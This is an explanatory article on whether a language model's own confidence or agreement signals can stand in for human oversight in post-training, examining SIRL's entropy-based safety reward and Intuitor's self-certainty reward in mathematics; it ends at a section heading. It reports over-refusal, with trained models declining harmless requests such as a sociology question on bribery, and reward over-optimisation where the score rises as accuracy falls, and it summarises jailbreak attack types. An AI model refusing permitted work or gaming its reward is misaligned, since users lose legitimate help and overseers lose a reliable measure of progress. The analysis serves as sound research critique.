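# Can a model's internal signals replace human oversight in training?

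## What an internal signal is, and what people supply in training

A language model is a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of writing. They then train it to answer questions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests. For this second round, called post-training, they have relied heavily on people to rank answers, write correct solutions or mark responses as harmful.

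Some newer methods avoid much of that work by using a number from the model itself to guide its training, such as how concentrated its probabilities are or how many of its attempts end in the same answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from internal feedback in *No Free Lunch*. An internal signal is any quantity computed from a model's own probabilities, samples, self-given scores or activations and used to train that model.

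Human oversight of a training run involves at least four separate jobs, and a method that takes over one of them may leave people still doing the others. This makes it hard to say whether such a signal can replace oversight without considering each job separately.

### The training loop

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning. A program gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, and gives each response a score, called the reward. The program then changes the model's parameters slightly so that the tokens in high-scoring responses become more likely and those in low-scoring responses less likely, and repeats the process with new prompts. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning that they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

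Nothing in this loop depends on where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and that reward model does the scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the code that the model wrote against tests. An internal signal goes into the same slot. (A compiler or a proof checker needs no human marker either, but its verdict comes from outside the model, so it does not count as an internal signal.)

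Most of the methods at issue turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The usual algorithm before it, PPO, trained an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

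A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The reward of response i is r_i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. The result, A_i, is the response's advantage, which can be positive or negative. In the basic version, every token of the response receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and Zhang and colleagues used groups of 8.

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.11, so the advantages are roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Four responses to a different prompt that score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 get the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the level of the scores. Scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 also give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

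So GRPO compares a response only with the others in its group. The comparison doesn't measure whether a response is good enough or whether the whole group is bad. This does little harm with an answer key. If all four answers are wrong, all four rewards and advantages are zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.) Confidence scores, however, almost never tie. If four wrong answers have slightly different confidence scores, training still makes the highest-scoring one more likely.

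Many set-ups add a brake. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert reports that most implementations of training from human feedback still used such a penalty in 2026. Its strength varies a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and Zhang and colleagues to 0.005, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained with no such penalty at all. One cannot take the brake for granted.

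### Entropy, and what it leaves out

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, so low entropy in a model's next-token probabilities means high confidence. For next-token probabilities p, the formula is H = −Σ p ln p, measured in nats. With a vocabulary of four tokens, if the model gives them probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. If it gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equal probabilities. For a whole response, a program averages the entropy over all token positions.

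Entropy depends only on the set of probabilities, regardless of which token has which. A model that assigns 0.97 to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia has the same entropy as one that assigns 0.97 to "Sydney", if the remainder is split in the same way.

The two distributions also illustrate how strong the KL penalty is. Suppose the reference model had the flatter distribution and training moved the policy to the sharper one. The KL divergence at that token would be about 0.77 nats, which lowers the objective by about 0.03 with a coefficient of 0.04, or about 0.004 with a coefficient of 0.005. Advantages are typically around 1 in size. The comparison is rough because training responds to slopes, not levels, but a penalty of this size slows a policy's drift towards certainty and does not obviously prevent it.

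A confidence reward trains a model to become more certain. Zhang and colleagues prove that rewarding low token-level entropy amounts to minimising the policy's entropy. An increase in confidence is therefore the expected result of such training, and experiments are needed to determine whether the model also becomes more accurate.

### Four kinds of internal signal

Confidence is the signal that takes the least computation, because the model has already produced the probabilities while writing the response. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists five formulas for it. Some average the entropy over the response and flip the sign, some take the probability of the whole response, one measures the gap between the two likeliest tokens, and one, self-certainty, measures how far the next-token probabilities are from a uniform spread. SIRL, a method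 for safety training, also uses a confidence reward. Such a reward works on any text, including essays and refusals that have no short correct answer. Its users have to assume that confident responses tend to be correct, and *DE-Venus* (2026), which offers several confidence rewards in its training framework, warns that an overconfident policy may reinforce its own errors.

Agreement among samples is a signal based on final answers. The program draws, say, sixteen responses to one mathematics problem, then gives reward 1 to those whose final answer matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. The hope is that correct reasoning leads to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. Agreement can be high even when confidence is low, since a model may spread its probability over many wordings that all arrive at the same number. The method requires a program that can tell whether two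 answers are the same. He and colleagues point out that mathematics suits this well, but that many general tasks offer no rule for counting votes.

In self-judgement, the model grades a response or picks the better of two. The best-known earlier example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two responses against a written principle and its choices become training data. *JURY-RL* (2026) distinguishes signals from the model's own outputs from verdicts by a separate, usually stronger, model acting as judge. An outside judge has its own reliability problems, but it reduces a model's tendency to confirm itself. When the model being trained is also the judge, that check is missing, and Lambert cites evidence that language models prefer their own responses to those of other models.

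The last kind of signal comes from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between the input text and the next-token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from these activations, such as whether a statement contains a factual error, and its output can serve as a reward. This kind fits the description "no human labels" least well, because the probe usually has to learn from examples that people have labelled, even though the policy does not.

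### What people supply

People have to set the goal, such as solving mathematics problems or refusing to help with weapons. In practice, this includes picking the prompts and deciding which quantity will stand in for success. They supply the labels from which a reward normally comes: correct answers, preferences between responses, or judgments of what is harmful or harmless. They check the results from outside, on held-out problems or by reading transcripts. They also decide when to stop, which saved version of the model to keep, and whether to discard the run.

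Wilson and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model twice from the same starting point, once with an answer key as the reward and once with majority votes. No human label entered the reward in the second run, but the researchers still chose mathematics as the subject and wrote the rule that finds the final answer in a response. They also measured progress on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems with known answers, and could compare the two runs only because an answer key existed.

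People also decide when to stop training, which is easy to overlook. When Zhang and colleagues trained several general-purpose base models on confidence rewards, accuracy typically rose for the first 20 or so steps and then declined. The confidence reward does not indicate when to stop. The researchers could locate the peak because they had test problems with known answers.

One reason to look for a substitute for human judgement is cost. Lambert puts a human preference judgement at a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, and a judgement from a leading AI model at less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost $100,000 to $1 million from people and under $1,000 from a model. A confidence score needs no second model, so it costs even less.

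The other reason, which would apply even if labels were free, is that people may not know the right answer. He et al. argue that reliable correct answers become increasingly hard to obtain as models reach or pass human experts in specialised fields. For example, a person who cannot follow a proof cannot mark it. People also make marking errors on problems well within human competence. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a collection of trained annotators' step-by-step marks on mathematical solutions, are wrong.

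That figure alone doesn't justify replacing the annotators, because how the errors are distributed matters more than how often labels are wrong. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. Wilson and colleagues show that if each correct-or-incorrect label is flipped independently with probability ε, below one half, the expected GRPO update (leaving out the division by the standard deviation) keeps its direction and shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its length. At ε = 0.3, it is 40% as long. When they flipped the same share of labels by a rule common to all prompts, marking down the longest correct responses and marking up the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost that direction. Scattered human mistakes resemble the independent flips, while a model that is systematically overconfident about one kind of response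 would produce errors more like those from the common rule.

### Does the signal survive being trained on?

The case for rewarding each of these signals starts from an observed correlation. A model's confident answers are more often right than its hesitant ones, which suggests rewarding confidence, and its most common answer usually beats a single attempt, which suggests rewarding agreement. But these correlations were observed in models that weren't being trained to raise the signal, and they may not hold once a model is.

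Goodhart's law is an old reason to doubt that internal signals can replace human oversight. The economist Charles Goodhart held that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Lambert describes the version seen in reward models, called over-optimisation, in which the training score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised model really does improve on the measure, but the measure no longer tracks the goal.

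A reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy can raise its score only by writing something different. A reward based on an internal signal such as confidence depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it can rise when those probabilities become more concentrated, even if no answer improves.

Experiments so far have had mixed results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority voting and self-certainty as rewards on small models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, got worse at mathematics under both rewards while its training reward rose. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, held steady under majority voting, but training with self-certainty broke down after about 200 steps. Wilson and colleagues report more encouraging results for majority voting. Across five models, the update from majority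 votes pointed, on average over many prompts, in the same direction as the update from the answer key. In their full training runs, however, the model trained on the answer key did better on held-out problems.

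## Confident refusals as a safety reward

A program can check the solution to an equation, but in safety training someone has to decide whether a reply to a question about poisons is harmful. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the model's own confidence instead. Its method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), rewards the model for responses with low entropy, which indicates confidence.

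Models that have already learned to refuse harmful requests tend to be more confident when they refuse than when they comply, and SIRL relies on this pattern. After a short round of SIRL, four small models resisted nearly all of a large set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The abstract of the paper, which appeared at the major machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, concludes that effective alignment can "emerge from within" and anticipates safety mechanisms that "scale without extensive human oversight". The results are strong, but whether they support that conclusion depends on where the models' confidence came from and what else they learned to refuse.

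### The entropy gap

Shen and colleagues tested two of Meta's Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 jailbreak attempts. They compared the average entropy of safe responses with that of harmful ones.

| Model | Mean entropy, safe | Mean entropy, harmful | Gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 1.02 |
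| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.83 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Values around 0.8 count as large, but the groups still overlap a lot. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen harmful response would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen safe one about 76% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and about 66% on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 50% by chance.

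Entropy is therefore a rough guide to any single response. The method may still work, because training averages over tens of thousands of responses, and Wilson and colleagues showed that scattered errors in a reward do less harm than systematic ones.

The levels also differ between models. Safe responses from Qwen2.5-3B average 0.911, not far below the 1.016 average for harmful responses from Qwen2.5-7B, so no single cut-off would separate safe from harmful responses across all four models. GRPO avoids this problem by comparing only responses that one model wrote to one prompt.

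Shen and colleagues also measured the entropy of individual tokens. Safe refusals had low entropy from the first few tokens, while the entropy of harmful responses stayed higher and varied more. The researchers then grouped tokens by meaning. Words that express refusal or name a danger ("I cannot", "sorry", "illegal") had the lowest entropy. Words that signal willingness to help ("sure", "certainly", "steps") had the highest, and ordinary function words fell in between.

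Their explanation is that models learn to refuse by rehearsing a small number of formulas. They write the response of a safety-trained model to a harmful request q as a mixture:

P(o | q) ≈ Σ α_r · P(o | r)

The sum runs over learned refusal templates r, and α_r is the weight of each. Every template is a highly concentrated distribution. For example, after "I can't", "help with that" is nearly certain to follow. A jailbreak pushes the model away from these templates and into text it was trained on less, where its next-token probabilities are more spread out.

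They also make the formal point that such a mixture has much lower entropy than a uniform distribution over all possible responses. This is true but doesn't explain the gap, because the harmful responses are also far below uniform. Their entropy is 1.0 to 1.4 nats per token, while a uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens has about 11.5. The explanation therefore has to come from the rehearsal.

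Rehearsal plausibly explains why refusals are predictable. Shen and colleagues go further and say that models inherently "know" when they should refuse, but the entropy gap could exist even if that were false.

### What the reward compares

SIRL's reward is the average entropy with its sign flipped:

r_i = −(1/T) Σ H_t

T is the number of tokens in response i, and H_t is the entropy of the next-token probabilities at position t. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages.

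Suppose a model asked for a phishing email writes two refusals, with average entropies of 0.48 and 0.50, and two compliant answers, with 1.15 and 1.20. The mean reward is −0.8325 and the standard deviation is about 0.343. The refusals get advantages of about +1.03 and +0.97, and the compliant answers get about −0.93 and −1.07, so training makes both refusals more likely, as intended.

This calculation doesn't take harm into account, so a request for a birthday invitation would produce the same advantages if the four entropies were the same. A model will rarely refuse to write an invitation, but suppose it writes three helpful replies with entropies of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and one refusal with 0.5. The refusal gets an advantage of about +1.65, more than either refusal got in the phishing example, because its entropy stands out more from the others in its group.

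The formula mostly doesn't lower the reward for refusing a harmless request, even when the model strongly prefers to help. The entropy at the first token depends only on the prompt, so all four responses share the same value. Suppose the model opens with "Sure" 98% of the time and with "I", the start of "I can't", 2% of the time. The entropy at that position is about 0.10 nats whichever word the program draws. Apart from a small effect of length, the responses differ in reward only because of how predictable each one is after its opening, and a stock refusal is very predictable.

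How often this happens depends on the model's initial refusal rate. At 2%, about 8% of groups of four replies contain at least one refusal. In the rest, the update reinforces the most predictable helpful reply and does not directly push the model towards refusing.

A reward that favours refusals makes few mistakes when nearly all the training prompts are harmful, because refusing is then nearly always right. How the model responds to other prompts depends on how the training generalises.

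### Training and results

Shen and colleagues took their prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety training dataset that also includes human judgements of responses. SIRL used only the prompts. Training ran for 30 steps with 512 prompts per step, or 15,360 in total, and the model wrote four responses to each prompt. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, a fifth of the value in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on confidence rewards.

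The main test used 20 types of attack to disguise 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The attacks fall into four classes: optimisation against a model's outputs or gradients, rewording that hides the intent, ready-made role-play templates, and automated search for prompts that work. Defence success rate is the share of these requests that a model does not fulfil. The researchers also trained each model with three conventional methods that depend on human judgements. Supervised fine-tuning imitates safe responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and their version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used an existing safety reward model.

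| Defence success (%) | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLHF | SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3 | 88.3 | 98.2 | 87.8 | 99.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6 | 86.1 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 87.9 | 97.5 | 93.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 86.6 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 99.9 |

SIRL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B from 15.7% to 0.9%. It beat every rival on every model, though its lead over DPO was only 0.9 to 3.9 points.

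Supervised fine-tuning looks like a weak baseline here. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 77.6 to 31.8 and left Llama-3.2-3B more vulnerable to jailbreaks than before. Fine-tuning on safe responses need not do that much damage, so beating this run is little evidence about human labels in general. The comparison with DPO is more informative, and training on labels with DPO improved safety nearly as much as the confidence reward did.

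Models trained with SIRL kept their general abilities. Llama-3.1-8B went from 49.0 to 51.2 on MATH-500 and from 59.1 to 61.0 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B went from 77.6 to 78.6 on MATH-500 and from 69.5 to 70.3 on HumanEval. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so a single score near 50% has a standard error of about two points, and the mathematics results show no clear change. On AlpacaEval, which measures conversational ability, the two Qwen models fell slightly, from 50 to 48.5 and 47.7.

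One of the researchers' checks for refusals looks for stock openings such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't assist", which SIRL makes more likely. A model could pass this check by apologising and then answering the request. But the researchers also had large language models rate the responses, and SIRL remained the best method under each judge, so the improvement is not an artefact of phrase-matching. Under any judge, however, a model that refused every request, harmful or not, would score 100% on defence success.

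#### What the controls rule out

Shen and colleagues repeated the training with other rewards. When they reversed the sign, so that training favoured high entropy, defence success on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.3% to 72.1%. A random reward left it nearly unchanged, at 85.2%. On Qwen2.5-3B, the reversed reward gave 76.3% and the random one 84.9%. The gain therefore comes from rewarding confidence, not merely from training on these prompts.

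A third control rewarded low perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's chosen tokens were. Defence success reached 98.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and 97.6% on Qwen2.5-3B, close to SIRL's results. Unlike entropy, perplexity depends on which token the model chose, and this could matter for harmless requests. If a fifteen-token refusal opens with a word of probability 0.02, that word adds 3.9 nats to the total negative log-probability, or about 0.26 nats per token, so a perplexity reward would penalise a stray refusal at least slightly. Shen and colleagues chose entropy because it is simple to compute and interpret, and they did not compare the two rewards on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

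Two useful additional controls would have been a reward for short responses and a reward for opening with a stock phrase. Length is worth testing because the refusals shown in the paper are a sentence or two long, while the compliant answers are paragraphs long. If either reward worked as well as the entropy reward, it would be hard to argue that SIRL draws on a special internal sense of safety.

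#### Attacks aimed at the trained model

In the main test, Shen and colleagues prepared the attack prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and then used them on all the models. A determined attacker would tune the prompt against the model under attack, and the researchers also tried three attacks that do this. SIRL stopped every attempt on the Llama models and 94 to 97% on the Qwen models when the attack used the model's gradients. It stopped 89 to 100% when another model kept rewriting the request. The third attack, RandomSearch, tries random changes to a prompt and builds on the ones that help. Both Llama models still stopped every attempt, but the Qwen models stopped only 71 to 89%.

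The original abstract of *Safety Instincts* claims defence success of "89%+" against more than 20 methods, "from static prompts to adaptive attacks", but the 71% is well below that. The conference abstract replaces "adaptive attacks" with "automated attacks" and keeps the 89%. A reader would probably take this figure as a lower bound. It could be read more narrowly as covering only the prepared prompts, where SIRL on Qwen2.5-7B stopped over 90% of RandomSearch attempts, but RandomSearch is an automated attack too. For the weakest case, a better summary is that almost three in ten attempts got through.

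### Where the refusals came from

Before SIRL began, Meta and Alibaba had trained all four models to refuse harmful requests, and the models stopped between 83% and 96% of the attacks without SIRL. Shen and colleagues describe the models as aligned and say that SIRL draws on knowledge from that initial training. In that sense, the safety that came from within the models depended on earlier training by people.

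The prompts also reflected human judgement. They had no labels, but they came from a safety dataset, where a refusal is much more likely to be the right response. If the researchers had trained on a random sample of what people ask chatbots, the same formula would have rewarded confident refusals of harmless questions.

Shen and colleagues respond to the objection that a confidence reward only strengthens what a model already does. In mathematics, they say, gains that come merely from familiarity with the material are disappointing, because the goal is for a model to solve problems it could not solve before. But safety training aims for familiar behaviour, so that a model that already knows to refuse a dangerous request does so every time, regardless of wording.

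This reply holds when refusing is the right response and the model already refuses that kind of request some of the time. SIRL then strengthens that tendency until the model refuses reliably. Most of the jailbreak results fit this description.

The reply is weaker for dangers that the earlier safety training missed. If a model refuses some new kind of harmful request one time in twenty, about 81% of groups of four answers will contain no refusal. In those groups, training strengthens the most confident of the four harmful answers. If the model never refuses such requests, no group will contain a refusal for SIRL to reward.

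SIRL could fail altogether on a model that confidently complies with harmful requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, began some of their experiments with "uncensored" versions of Llama and Qwen, which complied with roughly 80 to 90% of the harmful requests in three test sets. It is not known whether these models' harmful answers have lower entropy than their refusals. If they do, SIRL would make the models more dangerous while its reward rose as usual. Shen and colleagues did not test SIRL on a poorly aligned model. A search in October 2026 found no such test by anyone else, no independent replication of SIRL and no public reviews of their paper.

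### A judgement of harm or a memorised sentence?

The entropy gap may arise because the model detects that a request is harmful, or only because it has a stock sentence for refusing. Both explanations predict confident refusals under jailbreaks, the only setting in which Shen and colleagues compared the two kinds of response. But if low entropy reflects detected harm, mistaken refusals of harmless requests should have clearly higher entropy than correct refusals, whereas if it reflects a stock sentence, the two should have similar entropy. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for these models.

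There is good evidence that at least one of these models uses stock sentences. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the replies. Llama-3.1-8B, which has the widest entropy gap in SIRL's tests, gave no reason in 77% of its refusals. The researchers describe the refusals of this and two other older models as relatively "templatic".

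Newer models refuse differently from older ones. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals appealed to ethics, and 39% included some safe help in place of what the user asked for. Explanations and alternatives vary from one request to the next, so they are probably less predictable than "I can't help with that". The entropy gap could therefore be narrower in newer models, and SIRL might push them back towards curt refusals, but this is an untested guess.

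Work on repetitive training data also favours the template reading. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that safety data was less varied in wording than general instruction data. Its token entropy was about 9.18, against 12.05, and its variety of two-word sequences was less than a quarter as high. (This entropy describes the training text, whereas SIRL's describes a model's predictions.) As they raised the share of these repetitive safety examples from 0 to 40%, the rate at which the model refused harmless test requests rose from 63% to 84%.

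*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides each training example into a stock refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale for refusing. Models trained on the rationales alone made fewer mistaken refusals and stayed about as safe. According to the paper, the stock statements led models to react to surface cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about photography.

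This may be a problem for SIRL, because the lowest-entropy tokens in its analysis are mostly those of the refusal statement. The reward is likely to strengthen the part of a refusal that least distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The evidence is indirect, since these experiments used fixed training examples, while SIRL trains a model on its own responses.

Safety training can lower entropy even when it doesn't reward low entropy. *Beyond SFT* (2025) trained reasoning models for safety with reinforcement learning and measured entropy at the tokens where a model reflects on its reasoning. On a safety benchmark, the RL-trained model had lower average entropy at these tokens than any other variant. In SIRL's comparison, RLHF also lowered entropy, though more slowly than SIRL did. Training a model to refuse seems to make its refusals more predictable whatever the reward is.

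One result does support Shen and colleagues. Their models resisted many kinds of disguised attack after training on prompts with no attacks built in, which the researchers take as a sign of basic safety reasoning. A general shift towards refusing would also produce that result, but it should have lowered the mathematics and coding scores, which held steady at step 30. The trained models could evidently still tell an algebra problem from a jailbreak, but it is harder to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that share their vocabulary.

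The paper's examples show how fine that distinction can be. One prompt asks for a theoretical explanation of how people bribe university officials, to be used in a sociology paper. The original Llama-3.2-3B describes the process in general terms. After SIRL, the model declines, which the paper presents as an improvement. A sociologist might disagree, and measuring entropy cannot show which view is right.

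### Over-refusal and the decision to stop

Making models safer on harmful prompts often makes them refuse harmless requests too, a side effect called over-refusal (Kim and Kumar, 2026, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*). SIRL also has this side effect. In all four models Shen and colleagues studied, scores on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose early in training and then declined as the models became more cautious and occasionally refused harmless questions.

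They dealt with it by stopping early. Training was scheduled for 50 steps, but every reported result comes from step 30, where they saw the best balance between safety and ability. Further training made the model marginally safer and raised the risk of over-refusal. As in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics runs, the researchers couldn't tell from the reward when to stop and needed test questions with known answers. AMC is also one of the reported ability scores, so those scores may look slightly better than if the researchers had used separate questions to choose the stopping point.

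The KL penalty also needed careful tuning, because the setting with the highest defence success did the most damage to the model's general ability. With the coefficient at 0.0001, defence success reached 99.7%, but the score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell by 5.6 points and the HumanEval score fell by 3.7. At 0.01, the penalty kept the model so close to its starting point that defence success reached only 93.6%. A coefficient of 0.005 gave 98.3% defence success and the best general scores.

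None of this measures over-refusal directly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested another kind of defence for over-refusal by counting refusals on seven ordinary benchmarks and on XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming keywords. Deep Alignment, one of the rival defences it compared, often refused at least 10% of harmless requests. The SIRL paper reports no results on XSTest or a similar set, so the over-refusal rate of its models at step 30 is unknown.

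Safety training can make a model refuse most or all harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Xue and colleagues rewrote harmful training requests to remove only the harmful part. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, an uncensored Llama model refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests. After supervised training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. It still refused 71% when the training also included general harmless examples, which were given 80% of the weight.

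The model refused fewer harmless requests when its harmless training data resembled the harmful data. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general examples with 248 built from the cleaned-up requests. Refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%, and refusals on a hard set of harmless prompts fell from nearly 100% to 59%. Safety declined a little, with attack success on one test set rising from 1.4% to 8%. This was ordinary supervised training, a much blunter method than 30 steps of SIRL, so the percentages don't apply to SIRL. But the new examples supplied information about which requests are harmless, which SIRL's reward does not contain.

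Other methods include information about harmfulness in the reward. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds a collection of harmless prompts and gives separate rewards for recognising that a prompt is harmless and for answering it. *SDGO*, by Ding, Sun and colleagues, still uses an internal signal, the model's own judgement of whether content is harmful. This judgement can be wrong, but the model identifies harmful content more reliably than it refuses it.

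### What people still supplied

SIRL did remove the need for people to mark responses during training, and it used no trained reward model. On these four models, measured safety was no lower than with DPO, which needs labelled pairs.

The researchers still chose the goal. They decided that the models should refuse these prompts, and they picked a dataset where refusal would usually be the right response. The labels' influence came mostly from earlier safety training by Meta and Alibaba, which taught the models to refuse confidently.

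People also designed the checks, which required judgement about what counts as harm. The paper counts a response as a successful defence if a judge model rates it below 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Under the printed instructions to the judge, however, only a 10 counts as a successful jailbreak. A reply rated 7 would be a failed defence under the first rule and a successful one under the second, and a person has to choose which rule to use.

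Finally, the researchers chose both the strength of the penalty and the stopping point, step 30, by looking at abilities that the reward did not measure. If they had relied on entropy alone, training would have continued into the stage where the models began to refuse mathematics questions.

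## Confidence as the only reward in mathematics

People can disagree about whether a refusal was justified, which makes it hard to tell when a confidence reward like SIRL's stops tracking safety. A mathematics problem usually has one correct final answer, so researchers can train a model with its own confidence as the only reward and check its accuracy against the answer key every few steps. They can also train a second copy of the model using the key and compare the two.

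Since 2025, several groups have trained models with confidence as the only reward, mostly on MATH, a collection of competition problems that includes 7,500 for training. At first this works surprisingly well, in some runs about as well as rewarding answers that match the answer key. With longer training, accuracy often falls while confidence keeps rising, and in some runs accuracy falls to zero.

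### Self-certainty

The best-known method of this kind is Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced. Its reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from a uniform one. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the value at one position is

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ ln(V · p_j)

where U is the uniform distribution and p_j is the probability of token j. The reward for a response is the average over all its positions.

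The background section gives two four-token distributions. The first has probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, so the products V · p are 3.88, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. Their logarithms are about 1.36, −3.22, −3.22 and −3.22, and self-certainty, the negative of their average, is about 2.08. The second distribution, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, has a self-certainty of about 0.12. A uniform distribution scores 0.

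Entropy ranks these distributions in the same order, but it weights each token by its own probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly matter. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally. Suppose the sharper distribution changes to 0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001 and 0.0001. Entropy falls only from 0.17 to 0.14 nats, while self-certainty nearly doubles, from 2.08 to 4.10. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them very unlikely at any given position, so much of the score depends on how little probability the model gives those tokens. Self-certainty also has no upper limit, whereas entropy can't go below zero.

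Two other groups had reported in 2025 that rewarding low entropy alone improves reasoning, but Zhao and colleagues found this reward fragile. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with it, ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt. With the 3-billion-parameter version, performance peaked at about the same level under both rewards, then declined steadily under the entropy reward but held for two passes through the data under self-certainty.

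Rewards based on the probability of the whole response also failed. Rewarding the total log-probability made answers shorter, because every extra token lowers the total. Dividing that total by the answer's length made answers longer, and training again broke down.

### What Intuitor achieved

Zhao and colleagues replaced the answer key in GRPO with self-certainty and changed nothing else. Each update used 128 problems with seven responses each, and one pass through the training problems took 58 updates. They tested the trained models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 and two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O. Neither model saw any coding problems during this training.

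| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on answer key | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 |
| Trained with Intuitor | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Trained on answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Trained with Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

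In mathematics, models trained with Intuitor scored within two to four points of models trained with the answer key, which is a strong result for a reward that contains no information about the right answers.

In the 58 steps that took the smaller model from 0.2% to 71.1%, much of what it learned was to respond coherently, not to do grade-school mathematics. Before training, it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive gibberish. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model with enough knowledge to begin with. Intuitor didn't improve the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy was near zero.

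On the 3B model, Intuitor's gains came very early. After 10 steps, it scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500, while the model trained with the answer key scored 75.8% and 59.6%. By the end, the key-trained model had gained several more points, and Intuitor had slipped to 79.2% and 61.2%. The drop is small enough to be noise, but the last 48 steps evidently did not improve Intuitor's performance in mathematics.

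The abstract also claims better generalisation to coding, but this result is less secure because it depends on the KL penalty. At the default coefficient of 0.005, the 3B model solved 15.3% of LiveCodeBench. At 0.0001 it solved 9.0%, and with no penalty it solved 8.1%, slightly worse than before training. MATH-500 scores hardly changed across these settings. The advantage on LiveCodeBench disappeared in larger models. Intuitor scored 19.0% against 20.0% for training with the answer key at 7 billion parameters, and 30.0% against 29.6% at 14 billion. Intuitor kept a lead of about four points on CRUXEval-O.

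#### Two ways to break it

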